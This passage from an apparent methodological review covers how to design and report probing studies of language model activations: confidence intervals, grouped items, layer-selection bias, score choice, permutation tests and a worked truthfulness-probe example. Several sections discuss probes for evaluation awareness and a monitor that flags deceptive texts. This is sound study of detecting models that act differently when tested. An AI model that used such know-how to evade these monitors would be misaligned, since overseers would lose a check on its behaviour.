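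An experimenter therefore needs to show that the intervention can change something before treating a lack of change as informative. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) set a check for this in advance. Its probes could read a model's final answer from its activations while the model was still writing out its reasoning, and the researchers tried to steer those activations towards other answers. The steering failed the check, so they drew no conclusion about whether the model uses what the probes read. In a follow-up, they swapped whole vectors at layer 20 of Qwen3.5-4B between runs. This often changed which answer the model mentioned next, but the eventual answer changed in only 0.5% of cases, compared with 0.3% without a swap. They did not conclude that the eventual answer is independent of those vectors, because they had not decided beforehand how small an effect would count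 as none.

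## How certain is the measured accuracy?

Many comparisons between probes, layers and controls depend on accuracy differences of a few percentage points. But a probe's measured accuracy is an estimate, and it would have been different with other test items, another random seed or another layer.

### Sampling error

If a probe gets a share p of n independent test items right, the standard error of that share is

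SE = √(p(1 − p)/n).

The standard error is roughly how far the measured accuracy tends to be from the accuracy the probe would have on unlimited items of the same kind. For an accuracy of 80% on 400 items, it is √(0.8 × 0.2/400) = 0.02, or 2 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, so it runs from about 76% to 84%. Halving the interval's width takes four times as many items.

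Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends reporting the standard error with every benchmark score, and the same advice applies to probes. A confidence interval based on this standard error assumes that the errors follow a normal distribution, and *Position* (2025) warns against this assumption with fewer than a few hundred items. If a probe gets 20 out of 20 items right, the formula gives a standard error of zero, as if the probe could never fail. Wilson's interval, a standard alternative for small samples, runs from 84% to 100%.

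### Items that come in groups

The formula also assumes that the items are independent. Many probing datasets instead fill in templates such as "The city of X is in Y". If a probe misclassifies one sentence from a template, it will probably misclassify others, so ten such sentences provide less evidence than ten unrelated ones. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, measures this loss with a formula from survey statistics:

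design effect = 1 + ρ(m − 1).

Here m is the number of items per group, and ρ is the correlation between the results on two items from the same group. If 400 sentences come from 40 templates and ρ is 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 0.5 × 9 = 5.5, so the 400 sentences count as 73 independent ones. For an accuracy of 80%, the standard error rises from 2 to 4.7 points, and the interval widens to 71–89%.

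The size of the correction depends on the data. Miller calculated it for two reading tests that ask several questions about each passage. On DROP, which has about 16 questions per passage, the standard error tripled from 0.44 to 1.34 points. On RACE-H, which has about three, it rose only from 0.46 to 0.51. *GYROval* points out that corrections tend to be too small with fewer than about 50 groups, so the corrected error for 40 templates would still be somewhat too low.

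### Comparing two probes

When two probes classify the same items, only the items on which one is right and the other wrong affect the comparison. Suppose probe A gets 80% of 400 items right and probe B gets 83%, a difference of 12 items. If B alone is right on 32 items and A alone on 20, McNemar's test gives (32 − 20)²/(32 + 20) = 2.8, which is below the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level. If B alone is right on 16 items and A alone on 4, the result is 12²/20 = 7.2, which is significant. The accuracies are the same in both cases, so a reader cannot tell which case applies unless the paper reports the disagreements or the standard error of the difference.

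Even a significant difference may disappear when researchers train the probes again. Voita and Titov trained the same part-of-speech probe on ELMo with several random seeds, which set the probe's starting weights, among other things. With one seed, accuracy was 97.48% on layer 1 and 97.31% on layer 2. Another seed reversed the ranking, with 97.38% on layer 1 and 97.48% on layer 2. The test set had 56,684 words, so each accuracy has a standard error below 0.07 percentage points if the words are independent. A researcher who used only the first seed might well have found layer 1's lead of 96 words significant. A larger test set would not reduce this variation, which comes from training, but training with several seeds shows how large it is.

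Seeds can also determine which examples go into the training and test sets. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, probed OLMo-2 1B, a small open model, at successive stages of its training. The dataset had 200 pairs of sentences about acts whose morality depends on context, such as lying to protect a brother or to humiliate him. The probes' average accuracy first reached 70% after 4,000 steps of the model's training with two of the four random splits, and after 7,000 steps with the other two.

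### Choosing the best layer

Researchers usually train a probe on every layer and report the best result. Suppose a model has 80 layers, none of which contains information about the property, and the test set has 400 items, half of them positive. Each probe's accuracy then varies around 50% with a standard error of 2.5 points. The highest of 80 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.4 standard errors above the mean, so the best probe will score about 56%. In a real model, neighbouring layers have similar vectors and their probes make similar mistakes, so the expected best score is lower.

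In their study of evaluation awareness, Nguyen and colleagues trained 480 probes, one for each of a model's 80 layers on each of six datasets. For each dataset, they kept the layer with the highest AUROC on prompts from one benchmark. The AUROCs they report, from 0.642 to 0.829, were measured on the same prompts, so they are somewhat too high. Luck in sampling the prompts explains little of the better scores. If the benchmark's 400 prompts are evenly divided between the two classes, the best of 480 independent random scores would have an AUROC of about 0.59. Selection can raise the AUROC by more than this when the texts in the two classes differ so much that meaningless directions separate them, as Noël found.

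Nguyen and colleagues chose the probe from layer 23 for further work. It scored 0.816, against 0.584 for prompt length and 0.517 for a random direction. But they drew the random direction only at layer 23, so they compared a probe selected from 80 candidates with a single random draw. Drawing a random direction at every layer and keeping the best would have been a fairer control.

They then tested the probes on other data, including 1,000 school maths problems and 500 real requests to ChatGPT, without changing the layers or the cut-offs. They had chosen the layers using a separate selection set, so choosing among 80 layers cannot have inflated these results. But they also used these results to choose one of the six probes, which biases that probe's results slightly upward again.

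More seriously, the probe with the highest AUROC, 0.829, may have been tested on the prompts used to train it. Its 280 training prompts are described as 70% of the benchmark subset that also supplied the test prompts. The whole subset would then have 400 prompts, which is also the size given for the test set. Nguyen and colleagues also calculated results without this benchmark to guard against such overfitting.

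When data is scarce, nested cross-validation lets the researcher choose a layer without permanently setting data aside for that choice. The researcher repeatedly holds out part of the data for testing and chooses the layer by cross-validation on the rest. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) did this with 444 programming tasks and 50 random splits. The most frequent choice, layer 30 with a particular penalty on large weights, was selected in only 16 splits, and neighbouring layers were statistically indistinguishable from it. The procedure gives a fair estimate of accuracy even when the researcher cannot tell from the data which layer is best.

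Reporting the accuracy of the best layer does not always inflate the result much. In *Character Information in Language Models* (2026), which probed 12 layers per model, the best layer's accuracy was only 0.1 to 1.9 points higher than that of layers chosen on other data. Mishra and colleagues call their choice of layer stable because, in the median case, eight layers had confidence intervals overlapping the best layer's. The choice therefore hardly affects the score, but the overlap also makes it hard to say where in the model the information is clearest.

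### How much data does a comparison need?

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the data requirements of probing*, propose starting with a small pilot study that measures the difference d between two probes' accuracies. The full study should then be large enough to bring each accuracy within d/2 of the best its probe family can achieve, because smaller errors cannot reverse the ranking. To find the number of training examples n, they solve a formula from learning theory:

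d/2 = √(2 ln(2|F|/δ)/n).

|F| is the number of different probes in the family, and δ is the accepted risk of failure, which they set at 10⁻⁸. They make the validation and test sets a quarter of the training set each, so the total is 1.5n. In one example, they compared BERT with a copy damaged by training on scrambled text. The pilot difference was 0.131, and the formula recommended 22,263 training examples.

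However, the calculation undercounts the possible probes. A linear probe on BERT has 769 weights, and Zhu and colleagues allow each weight 2³² values. That makes (2³²)⁷⁶⁹ probes, but they multiply 2³² by the number of weights instead. With the correct count, the formula would require about 7.9 million examples. The recommended number of examples also depends heavily on the pilot. It ranged from 158,315 to 4.6 million for a comparison of BERT with GloVe, a set of static word vectors.

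Their simulations are more useful. They repeatedly drew samples from the test results and counted how often McNemar's test found a significant difference. This share is the statistical power, and they aimed for at least 0.8. Distinguishing BERT from its damaged copy required 256 test sentences. Distinguishing BERT from GloVe on verb tense required 4,096, and 1,024 were not enough. Even 16,384 were too few to distinguish a linear probe from a small multilayer one at detecting swapped words. In such cases they advise concluding that the probes do not differ measurably, instead of collecting more data.

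To compare two probes with a power of 0.8, the number of test items needed is roughly 8 × (share of items on which exactly one probe is right)/(difference in accuracy)². In the example, probes A and B differ in accuracy by 0.03, so the comparison needs about 1,200 items if exactly one probe is right on 13% of them, and about 450 if that share is 5%. The formula assumes independent items, so a dataset built from templates needs more.

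### Which score to use

The choice of score matters most when one class is rare. Suppose a monitor has to find 50 deceptive texts among 1,000. Probe A ignores the text and always gives a 5% probability of deception. Probe B gives 100 texts a probability of 40%, and 40 of them are deceptive. It gives the other 900 a probability of 1.1%, and ten of them are deceptive. Probe C divides the texts the same way but gives the 100 suspicious ones a probability of 99%.

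| Score | A: ignores the text | B: informative | C: informative but overconfident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, cut-off at 50% | 95% | 95% | 93% |
| Balanced accuracy, cut-off at 50% | 50% | 50% | 87% |
| AUROC | 0.50 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Cross-entropy (lower is better) | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.33 |
| Calibration error (lower is better) | 0 | 0 | 0.06 |

Probe A is useless but has higher accuracy than C. B and C have the same AUROC because they rank texts equally well, but AUROC does not show that C's probabilities are wrong. C has worse cross-entropy than A because of its 60 confident false alarms, although adjusting C's probabilities would make it as good as B.

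Calibration error measures how far predicted probabilities are from observed frequencies. The researcher groups items by predicted probability, takes the gap between the average prediction and the share of positives in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. C has a gap of 0.99 − 0.40 = 0.59 on a tenth of the texts. A low calibration error is not enough on its own, since A's is zero. Calibration error matters when someone will act on the probabilities themselves.

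AUROC also doesn't show how many alarms will be false. In the example, B gives the higher probability to 80% of the deceptive texts and 6.3% of the honest ones. If those rates stayed the same but only five texts in 1,000 were deceptive, B's AUROC would still be 0.87, but only four of the roughly 67 texts given the higher probability would be deceptive, or 6% instead of 40%.

Mishra and colleagues found that their medical probes had useful AUROCs but severely miscalibrated raw probabilities. They fitted corrections on half of the held-out data and tested them on the other half, which contained only 100 items per writing style. Splitting those 100 items into ten groups leaves about ten in each, so even a perfectly calibrated probe could easily miss the usual calibration error target of 0.05 by chance.

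### Permutation tests and bootstrap intervals

A permutation test estimates how often a score as high as the real one would occur if the labels had nothing to do with the vectors. The researcher shuffles the labels B times, repeats the experiment each time and calculates

p = (1 + number of shuffles that score at least as high)/(1 + B).

With 200 shuffles, p cannot be lower than 1/201, or about 0.005. *Probing Spectrum-Like Organization of States of Mind in Transformer Representation Spaces* (2025) reports this value for all five representations it tested, so the p-values cannot show which result is strongest.

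Each shuffle should repeat every choice that could have raised the real score. *Excess Separability* (2026) picks the best layer again in each shuffle, which corrects for layer selection. *Same Evidence, Different Target* (2026) shuffles labels within groups of related scenarios and chooses the penalty on large weights again each time. If researchers test every layer separately, about one uninformative layer in 20 will pass the 5% threshold by chance. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) uses the Holm–Bonferroni correction, which sets stricter thresholds when there are more tests. But it compares accuracies over repeated random splits with a t-test, which treats the splits as independent. The splits overlap because they draw on the same sentences, so the p-values are probably too low.

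A bootstrap gives a confidence interval for scores, such as AUROC, that have no simple error formula. The researcher draws a new test set of the same size from the original, with replacement, so that some items appear more than once and others not at all, and then scores the probe on it. After perhaps 1,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the scores form the interval. If items come in groups, the researcher should draw whole groups. Mishra and colleagues did this by keeping the correct and wrong answers for each medical fact together. This bootstrap does not retrain the probe, so the interval leaves out the variation between seeds.

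Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) used both shuffling and bootstrapping in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* They traced which internal features of Gemma-2-2B contribute to a probe's score, drew the connections as a graph, and tried to predict the probe's accuracy from the graph's shape. Across four concepts at every layer, the rank correlation between predicted and actual accuracy was 0.89. None of 200 shuffles produced a correlation close to that, so p was below 0.005, and 500 bootstrap samples gave an interval from 0.724 to 0.964.

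The permutation test indicates that the result is unlikely to be due to chance, but the interval is probably too narrow. Palit and colleagues treated each combination of concept and layer as a separate group, although graphs from neighbouring layers shared about 90% of their features through much of the network. Layer 14 is therefore a weak test of a model fitted to layers 13 and 15. Sampling whole concepts would avoid this problem, but four concepts are too few for a useful interval. On the smaller Llama-3.2-1B, the correlation fell from 0.78 to 0.34 after they subtracted each concept's average accuracy, with an interval from −0.055 to 0.743. The evidence that graph shape predicts which layers suit a given concept is therefore weak for this model.

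### When every layer scores near the ceiling

Narrow intervals don't help compare layers if the task is so easy that probes score almost perfectly at every layer. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) probed GPT-2 Small and BERT for social bias. On the easier data, the AUROC was close to 1 at every layer, which hid differences that appeared on a mixed dataset. There, the best layer's AUROC was 0.009 to 0.060 higher than the last layer's, and in five of eight cases the best layer was the first or second.

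In June 2026 Reblitz-Richardson proposed a measure called fragility for such cases. After training a probe, the researcher adds random noise with standard deviation σ to every number in the test vectors. The critical noise is the smallest σ tested at which accuracy falls below 60%, and a low value means that the representation is fragile. For a linear probe, the critical noise depends on how far the examples are from the boundary between the classes. If all the examples are on the correct side, accuracy is 100% without noise, but it falls to 60% at a σ of about 7.9 when they are 2 units from the boundary and at a σ of about 2 when they are 0.5 units away.

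Reblitz-Richardson applied this to probes that distinguish morally loaded sentences, such as "She betrayed the woman", from neutral ones, such as "She greeted the woman". Average accuracy across OLMo-2 1B's layers was 94.2% after 4,000 training steps and 95.3% after 36,000. Over the same period, the average critical noise fell from 18.3 to 4.7, as if the representation had become much more fragile.

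Most of that change came from the scale of the activations. If every number in a vector doubles, its distance to the boundary doubles too, and the probe tolerates twice as much noise even though the classes are no better separated. Late layers in OLMo-2 have activations about eight times as large as early ones. When Reblitz-Richardson rescaled each layer's activations to the same size, the average critical noise changed only from 13.8 to 15.0. Late layers had tolerated up to 15 times as much noise as early ones before rescaling, but tolerated only about twice as much afterwards. Comparisons between layers or training stages therefore need rescaled activations.

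The best evidence for the measure comes from three versions of the model, one fine-tuned on fables and fairy tales, one on repeated statements such as "Stealing is wrong", and one on Darwin's writings. The probes' best accuracies were nearly identical, at 74% to 75%. After rescaling, the critical noise was 1.37 for the version trained on repeated statements, compared with 1.75 and 1.87 for the other two. The 95% interval for its difference from the version trained on fables and fairy tales barely excludes zero (0.01 to 0.91). The interval also leaves out variation between fine-tuning runs, which Reblitz-Richardson has not yet measured with several seeds.

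## How should a probing study be designed and reported?

Researchers need to decide what to claim before training any probes, because the claim determines which baselines, controls and interventions they need. Without the right ones, the study may measure the wrong thing, and a narrow confidence interval would then be of little use.

### The procedure

1. Write the claim as a sentence that some result would refute, and define the property well enough for two people to label the same examples alike.
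2. Choose the probe family and say why. A linear family suits a claim about easy extraction, while a claim of absence also needs flexible probes.
3. Fix the prompts, splits, candidate layers, token position and metric. Examples that share a word, fact or template belong in the same split, and the layer should be chosen on validation data.
4. Run the baselines with the same splits, classifier and metric as the probe, as Yu and colleagues did with their controls.
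5. Run a control for memorising in which the random labels recur in the test data.
6. Test for confounds on new topics, on new wordings and on examples where the confound and the property conflict.
7. If the claim is that the model uses the property, intervene, and check that the intervention changed what it was supposed to change.
8. Give an interval for every score and difference, allowing for related items and for variation between seeds.
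9. Word the conclusion no more strongly than the evidence allows.

A failed check may end the study early. For example, if a word-count classifier performs as well as the probe in step 4, there is little point in intervening until the two can be told apart on better data.

### The least evidence for each claim

| Claim | Least evidence | Wording this allows |
|---|---|---|
| The property is decodable | A score on held-out examples whose interval lies above that of always guessing the commonest label | "A linear probe predicts X from layer 12" |
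| The vector adds to the word or text | A gain over that baseline, or a gain in conditional probing | "Layer 12 adds information about X to the word" |
| Training made the difference | A gain over an untrained network, for several amounts of probe training data | "Training made X easier to predict" |
| The property is easy to extract | A learning curve or description length, compared with an untrained network | "A linear probe learns X from 500 examples" |
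| One layer or model is better than another | The same probe and data for both, several seeds and prompts, and an interval for the difference | "On these prompts, X is easier to extract from layer 5 than from layer 9" |
| The probe tracks the property | Success on held-out groups and on examples that reverse each suspected confound | "The probe follows X and not A or B" |
| The model uses the property | An intervention that changes the output as predicted, and more than a matched control does | "Changing X at layer 12 changes the answer" |
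| The model represents the property | Evidence of use, and errors that disappear when the researcher corrects the vector | "The model treated this noun as a verb" |
| The property is absent | Failure of several probe families across layers and tokens, with enough data to find an effect of a stated size | "None of these probes found X" |

The last row needs a power calculation, which most studies omit. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* points out that control tasks test whether a positive result is trustworthy, but a negative result is informative only if the test has enough statistical power. For example, if a probe's true accuracy is 58% and chance is 50%, a test on 100 items will miss the difference about two times in three.

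### Choices to fix in advance

Published descriptions of a probe often leave out choices that affect its score. Noël wrote 12 versions of one pipeline for measuring evaluation awareness, all consistent with the published description. They differed in details such as which layers to search, whether to average over whitespace tokens, whether to cut off long prompts and how the prompt file marks the end of a line. These choices accounted for 27.5% of the variance in the score, more than any other source and over ten times as much as the model. Noël therefore recommends reporting all such choices, along with the score for every prompt tried and the score of a direction that carries no information about the property.

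Researchers can also write down what they will conclude from each possible result before they collect any data. *Located but Not Releasable* (2026) archived its thresholds, test sets and seeds in advance, along with the exact claim it would make for every outcome, including failure. All three checks in the first stage failed, and the researchers used each failure to design the next stage.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends that studies state what they measure, quantify the uncertainty and compare the result with explicit null models. The title refers to a brain-scanning study in which standard analyses found responses to social scenes in a dead salmon. Following these recommendations would be a poor way to look for new ideas, and the paper exempts exploratory work from them. An exploratory study can try any number of layers and prompts, as long as a later study tests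 the best result on new data.

Null models often take little compute. *The Dead Salmons* notes that 20 random draws are enough for a p-value below 0.05. But the null model has to suit the method. The paper also suggests rotating the vectors at random, which would not work for a linear probe trained anew on the rotated vectors, because training can rotate the probe's weights to match and give the same score.

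### Checking the intervention

Many researchers remove a probe's direction from the vectors and treat the change in the model's accuracy as a measure of how much the model uses the property. *Refit the Probe* tested whether this removes the information, by training a new probe on the altered vectors. In a small Transformer that tracked how deeply brackets were nested, the old and new probes were both 100% accurate, although the removal had reduced the model's accuracy on the task by nearly a third. The removal had eliminated one copy or format of the information, but other directions still carried it.

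An apparent lack of effect on the model can mislead in the same way. Suppose a vector stores a yes-or-no value twice, as (y, y), and the probe reads the first copy while the model reads the second. Removing the first copy doesn't change the model's output, even though that output depends entirely on y. *Refit the Probe* therefore removed directions until no linear probe beat chance. Two pretrained models then lost 71% and 89% of their accuracy, while removing the same number of random directions reduced it by less than 3%.

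Every study that erases a property should train a new probe after the erasure and report the probe's score, since this takes little compute. A linear probe that scores at chance shows that the erasure removed the information linear probes can detect, though it may also have removed correlates of the property.

### A truthfulness probe from start to finish

In a hypothetical study, a researcher asks whether a model with 32 layers represents truth. Her dataset has 1,000 geographical claims, half of them true, each worded in four ways. Every prompt ends with the question of whether the statement is true, and a linear probe takes as input the vector of the last token before the model's answer. She splits the 4,000 statements at random and trains a probe on each layer, and the best one reaches 94% accuracy. She concludes in her draft that the model represents truth.

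She first runs the control for memorising, which gives each claim a random label shared by its four wordings. The probe scores 81% on it, because almost every claim in the test set also appears in the training set in a different wording. She therefore puts all four wordings of each claim in the same set, with 500 claims for training, 250 for choosing the layer and 250 for testing. The probe does best at layer 18 on the validation claims, and at that layer it scores 88% on the test claims. If results for the four wordings of a claim have a correlation of 0.6, the 1,000 test statements count as about 357 independent ones, and the 95% interval is 85% to 91%. She can now say that a linear probe predicts whether new geographical claims are true.

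On the same test claims, a word-count classifier scores 70% and a probe on an untrained copy of the network scores 66%. She can therefore add that the vector carries information that word counts miss, and that training made the labels easier to predict. But the model's own answers are 86% correct, and a probe given both the answer and the vector still scores 88%, so she has no good evidence that the probe reveals anything missing from the model's own answers.

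The probe scores 83% on claims about animals, so it does not depend entirely on geography. Next she suspects that it detects how probable a statement is as text. She collects 200 pairs in which the model assigns a higher probability to the false statement than to the true one, such as "The capital of Australia is Sydney" and the same sentence with "Canberra". The probe ranks the true statement higher in only 38% of the pairs. The model's answers favour the true statement in 80% of them, so the model's mistakes do not explain the probe's low score. She has to give up the claim that the probe tracks truth.

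Finally, she erases the linear difference between true and false statements at layer 18. A new probe scores 51%, so the erasure worked, and the model's accuracy falls from 86% to 72%. A random change of the same size lowers it only to 85%. The model therefore uses something that the erasure removed, but this may be information about likelihood rather than truth, because the true and false statements in her data also differ in likelihood.

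Her results table can serve as a template. The intervals allow for the groups of related statements.

| Entry | Score | Difference, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Probe: linear, layer 18, new claims | 88% (85–91) | |
| Baseline: commonest label | 50% | Probe +38 (35 to 41) |
| Baseline: word counts | 70% | Probe +18 (13 to 23) |
| Baseline: untrained network | 66% | Probe +22 (17 to 27) |
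| Baseline: model's own answer | 86% | Probe +2 (−1 to 5) |
| Control for memorising, original random split | 81% | Original probe +13 |
| Transfer: claims about animals | 83% (77–89) | |
| Transfer: likelihood reversed, pairs ranked correctly | 38% (31–45) | |
| Intervention: model's answers after erasure | 72% | −13 from the random change (−17 to −9) |
| Intervention: model's answers after random change | 85% | −1 from no change |
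| Check: new probe after erasure | 51% | |

Below the table, the researcher reports how many layers and seeds she tried, the size of each split and the full text of the prompts.

| First draft | Final version |
|---|---|
| The model represents whether statements are true, with 94% accuracy. | A linear probe on layer 18 predicts whether new geographical claims are true with 88% accuracy (85–91%). It does better than word counts but not measurably better than the model's own answer. It usually fails when the false statement is the likelier one, so it probably relies on likelihood. Erasing what separates true from false statements makes the model's answers worse, but this does not show that the model uses truth itself. |

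To make a stronger claim, she would have to train a new probe on data in which truth and likelihood often conflict, test it for other confounds and repeat the intervention.

### Wording the conclusion

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller et al., 2026) sorts claims into three levels, from lowest to highest: claims that two things are associated, claims that changing one changes the other, and claims about what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. Probe accuracy is evidence only for claims at the lowest level.

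Joshi and colleagues had a language model compare 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers with the methods behind them. Readers could take the wording of 53.5% of the claims to mean more than the method can establish, or 47% if conventional phrases such as "the circuit" are not counted. Claims worded two levels too strongly were typically probing results reported with the verb "encodes". Joshi and colleagues stress that the comparison does not measure whether the findings are correct. The percentages are rough because seven language models agreed only moderately on how strong the claims were.

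Researchers use the verb "encodes" inconsistently. The annotation instructions place it at the highest level, while the checklist from Joshi and colleagues gives "X encodes Y" as an example of the lowest. Barez and colleagues write that high selectivity indicates that a representation "genuinely encodes" the property, but a control task addresses only memorisation, not confounds. It is safer to name the probe, the layer and the data, and to write that the probe "predicts" the property.

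### Earlier attempts at a standard

Belinkov recommended in 2021 that every study define its model, its probe and the dataset for each, set lower and upper bounds, and choose controls to suit the property. Researchers should also measure the probe's complexity if they ask how easily a property can be extracted, and intervene if they ask whether the model uses it. Belinkov explicitly does not require every study to run every control, which is sensible because researchers who claim only that a property can be decoded gain little from an intervention. The advice does not cover confidence intervals or tests that reverse a confound.

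*Does My Representation Capture X?* (Ferreira, Rozanova and colleagues, 2021) introduced Probe-Ably, software that automates part of the procedure. The user supplies vectors and labels, and the program creates a control task, trains linear and multilayer probes with many settings, and plots accuracy and selectivity against the probe's complexity. Comparing 12 layers on one task, with two kinds of probe and 50 settings each, requires training 1,200 probes, not counting controls.

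Ferreira and colleagues advise users to distrust accuracy where selectivity falls, look for trends that hold across levels of complexity, and compare vectors of the same length where possible. Unless the user supplies a control task, Probe-Ably gives each example its own random label, so "selectivity" mostly measures how far accuracy exceeds chance. For their own demonstration on parts of speech, they supplied Hewitt and Liang's control task. Probe-Ably does not test for confounds or intervene on the model, so it would leave most of the work in the invented study still to be done.

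Ghosh and colleagues built checks into their October 2026 study of confidence signals before running it. Four of these had to succeed before the analysis that depended on them could count:

| Check | Requirement | What it caught |
|---|---|---|
| Grading | People agree with the automatic grades in at least 95% of 200 cases | Agreement was 97.5%, but all five errors were correct maths answers marked wrong because of their format |
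| Stated confidence | Three ways of asking correlate at 0.60 or more | None of the three pairs did |
| Probes | Some layer reaches an AUROC of 0.65 and beats shuffled labels and word counts, while a probe before the first layer stays within 0.10 of chance | One combination of model and question set scored 0.634 before the first layer, so they dropped it |
| Model comparison | Both versions of a model give usable confidence ratings | The version without instruction training used essentially two of the five labels, so they did not run the comparison |

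Ghosh and colleagues tested four of their five hypotheses. They refuted two, found no support for one and found partial support for one. The partly supported hypothesis was that probes become informative in earlier layers for factual questions than for reasoning. It passed its planned test, with a gap of 13.6% of the model's depth (interval 2.3 to 27.3). They still judged the result fragile, because they had probed only five depths and a permutation test gave p = 0.052. After seeing this result, they designed a follow-up at 21 depths, which gave a gap of 21.3% and p = 0.004.

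Their check on the probes only required a probe to beat the word-count baseline at some layer. But the hypothesis was about the earliest informative layer, where half of the probes that passed did not beat that baseline. A check has to test the same layer, data and comparison as the claim.

An interval for a probe's gain over a baseline should include the baseline's uncertainty, because the baseline is itself an estimate. *Excess Separability* used probes to look for signs that a model had seen benchmark questions in training, and subtracted a baseline for differences between the texts. One comparison gave p = 0.0075. When the study estimated the baseline again from other random splits, the estimates varied more than the null distribution used for the test. Including that variation raised p to 0.0745, and the study gave no verdict.

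### Choices that remain open

Choosing whether to report selectivity or information requires judgment. Selectivity is useful for choosing between equally accurate probes on the same vectors, but poor for ranking layers. Conditional probing, which measures information, is better for comparing representations, but it needs an untrained network for comparison because it does not show whether the model or the probe learned the task.

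A single number fits in an abstract but can hide a change in the ranking that a curve would show. Producing the curve requires training more probes, and it may not show a clear winner. Researchers who need one number should choose the point on the curve in advance and publish the full curve.

Linear probes may miss properties that a model stores non-linearly, but the success of a flexible probe is weaker evidence about the model. A reasonable default is to use a linear probe for positive claims and add a flexible one before claiming that a property is absent. A study of a feature with a known non-linear form should start with a probe of that form.

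### Does a checklist invite box-ticking?

A researcher can follow nine steps without thinking about any of them. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) argues that a self-reported checklist "verifies intention, not execution", and that someone who had invented their results could fill one in just as easily.

Evidence on existing checklists gives this objection some support. Language technology conferences introduced one in 2020, and *Reproducibility in NLP* (2023) analysed 10,405 responses to it. Authors reported more details than before, though the improvement may have stalled. Most reviewers who gave feedback found the checklist useful. But *From Guidelines to Practice* (2026) points out that most research on checklists measures how well authors report their work, not whether anyone can reproduce it.

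A checklist is harder to treat as a formality if the probing study reports numbers instead of ticks and states, for each check, which result would have changed the conclusion. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 benchmarks, recommends publishing a completed checklist with an explanation for every item skipped. In a probing study, a good explanation would be "no intervention, because we claim only decodability" rather than just "not applicable".

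Publishing the vectors, labels and code helps more, because other researchers can then run the checks. Noël could reanalyse two studies of evaluation awareness because both groups had released their data. Two of the released files had the axes for layers and test questions swapped relative to the rest. Whether the published score rises or falls with model size depends on which orientation is correct, and a checklist would probably not have revealed the problem.
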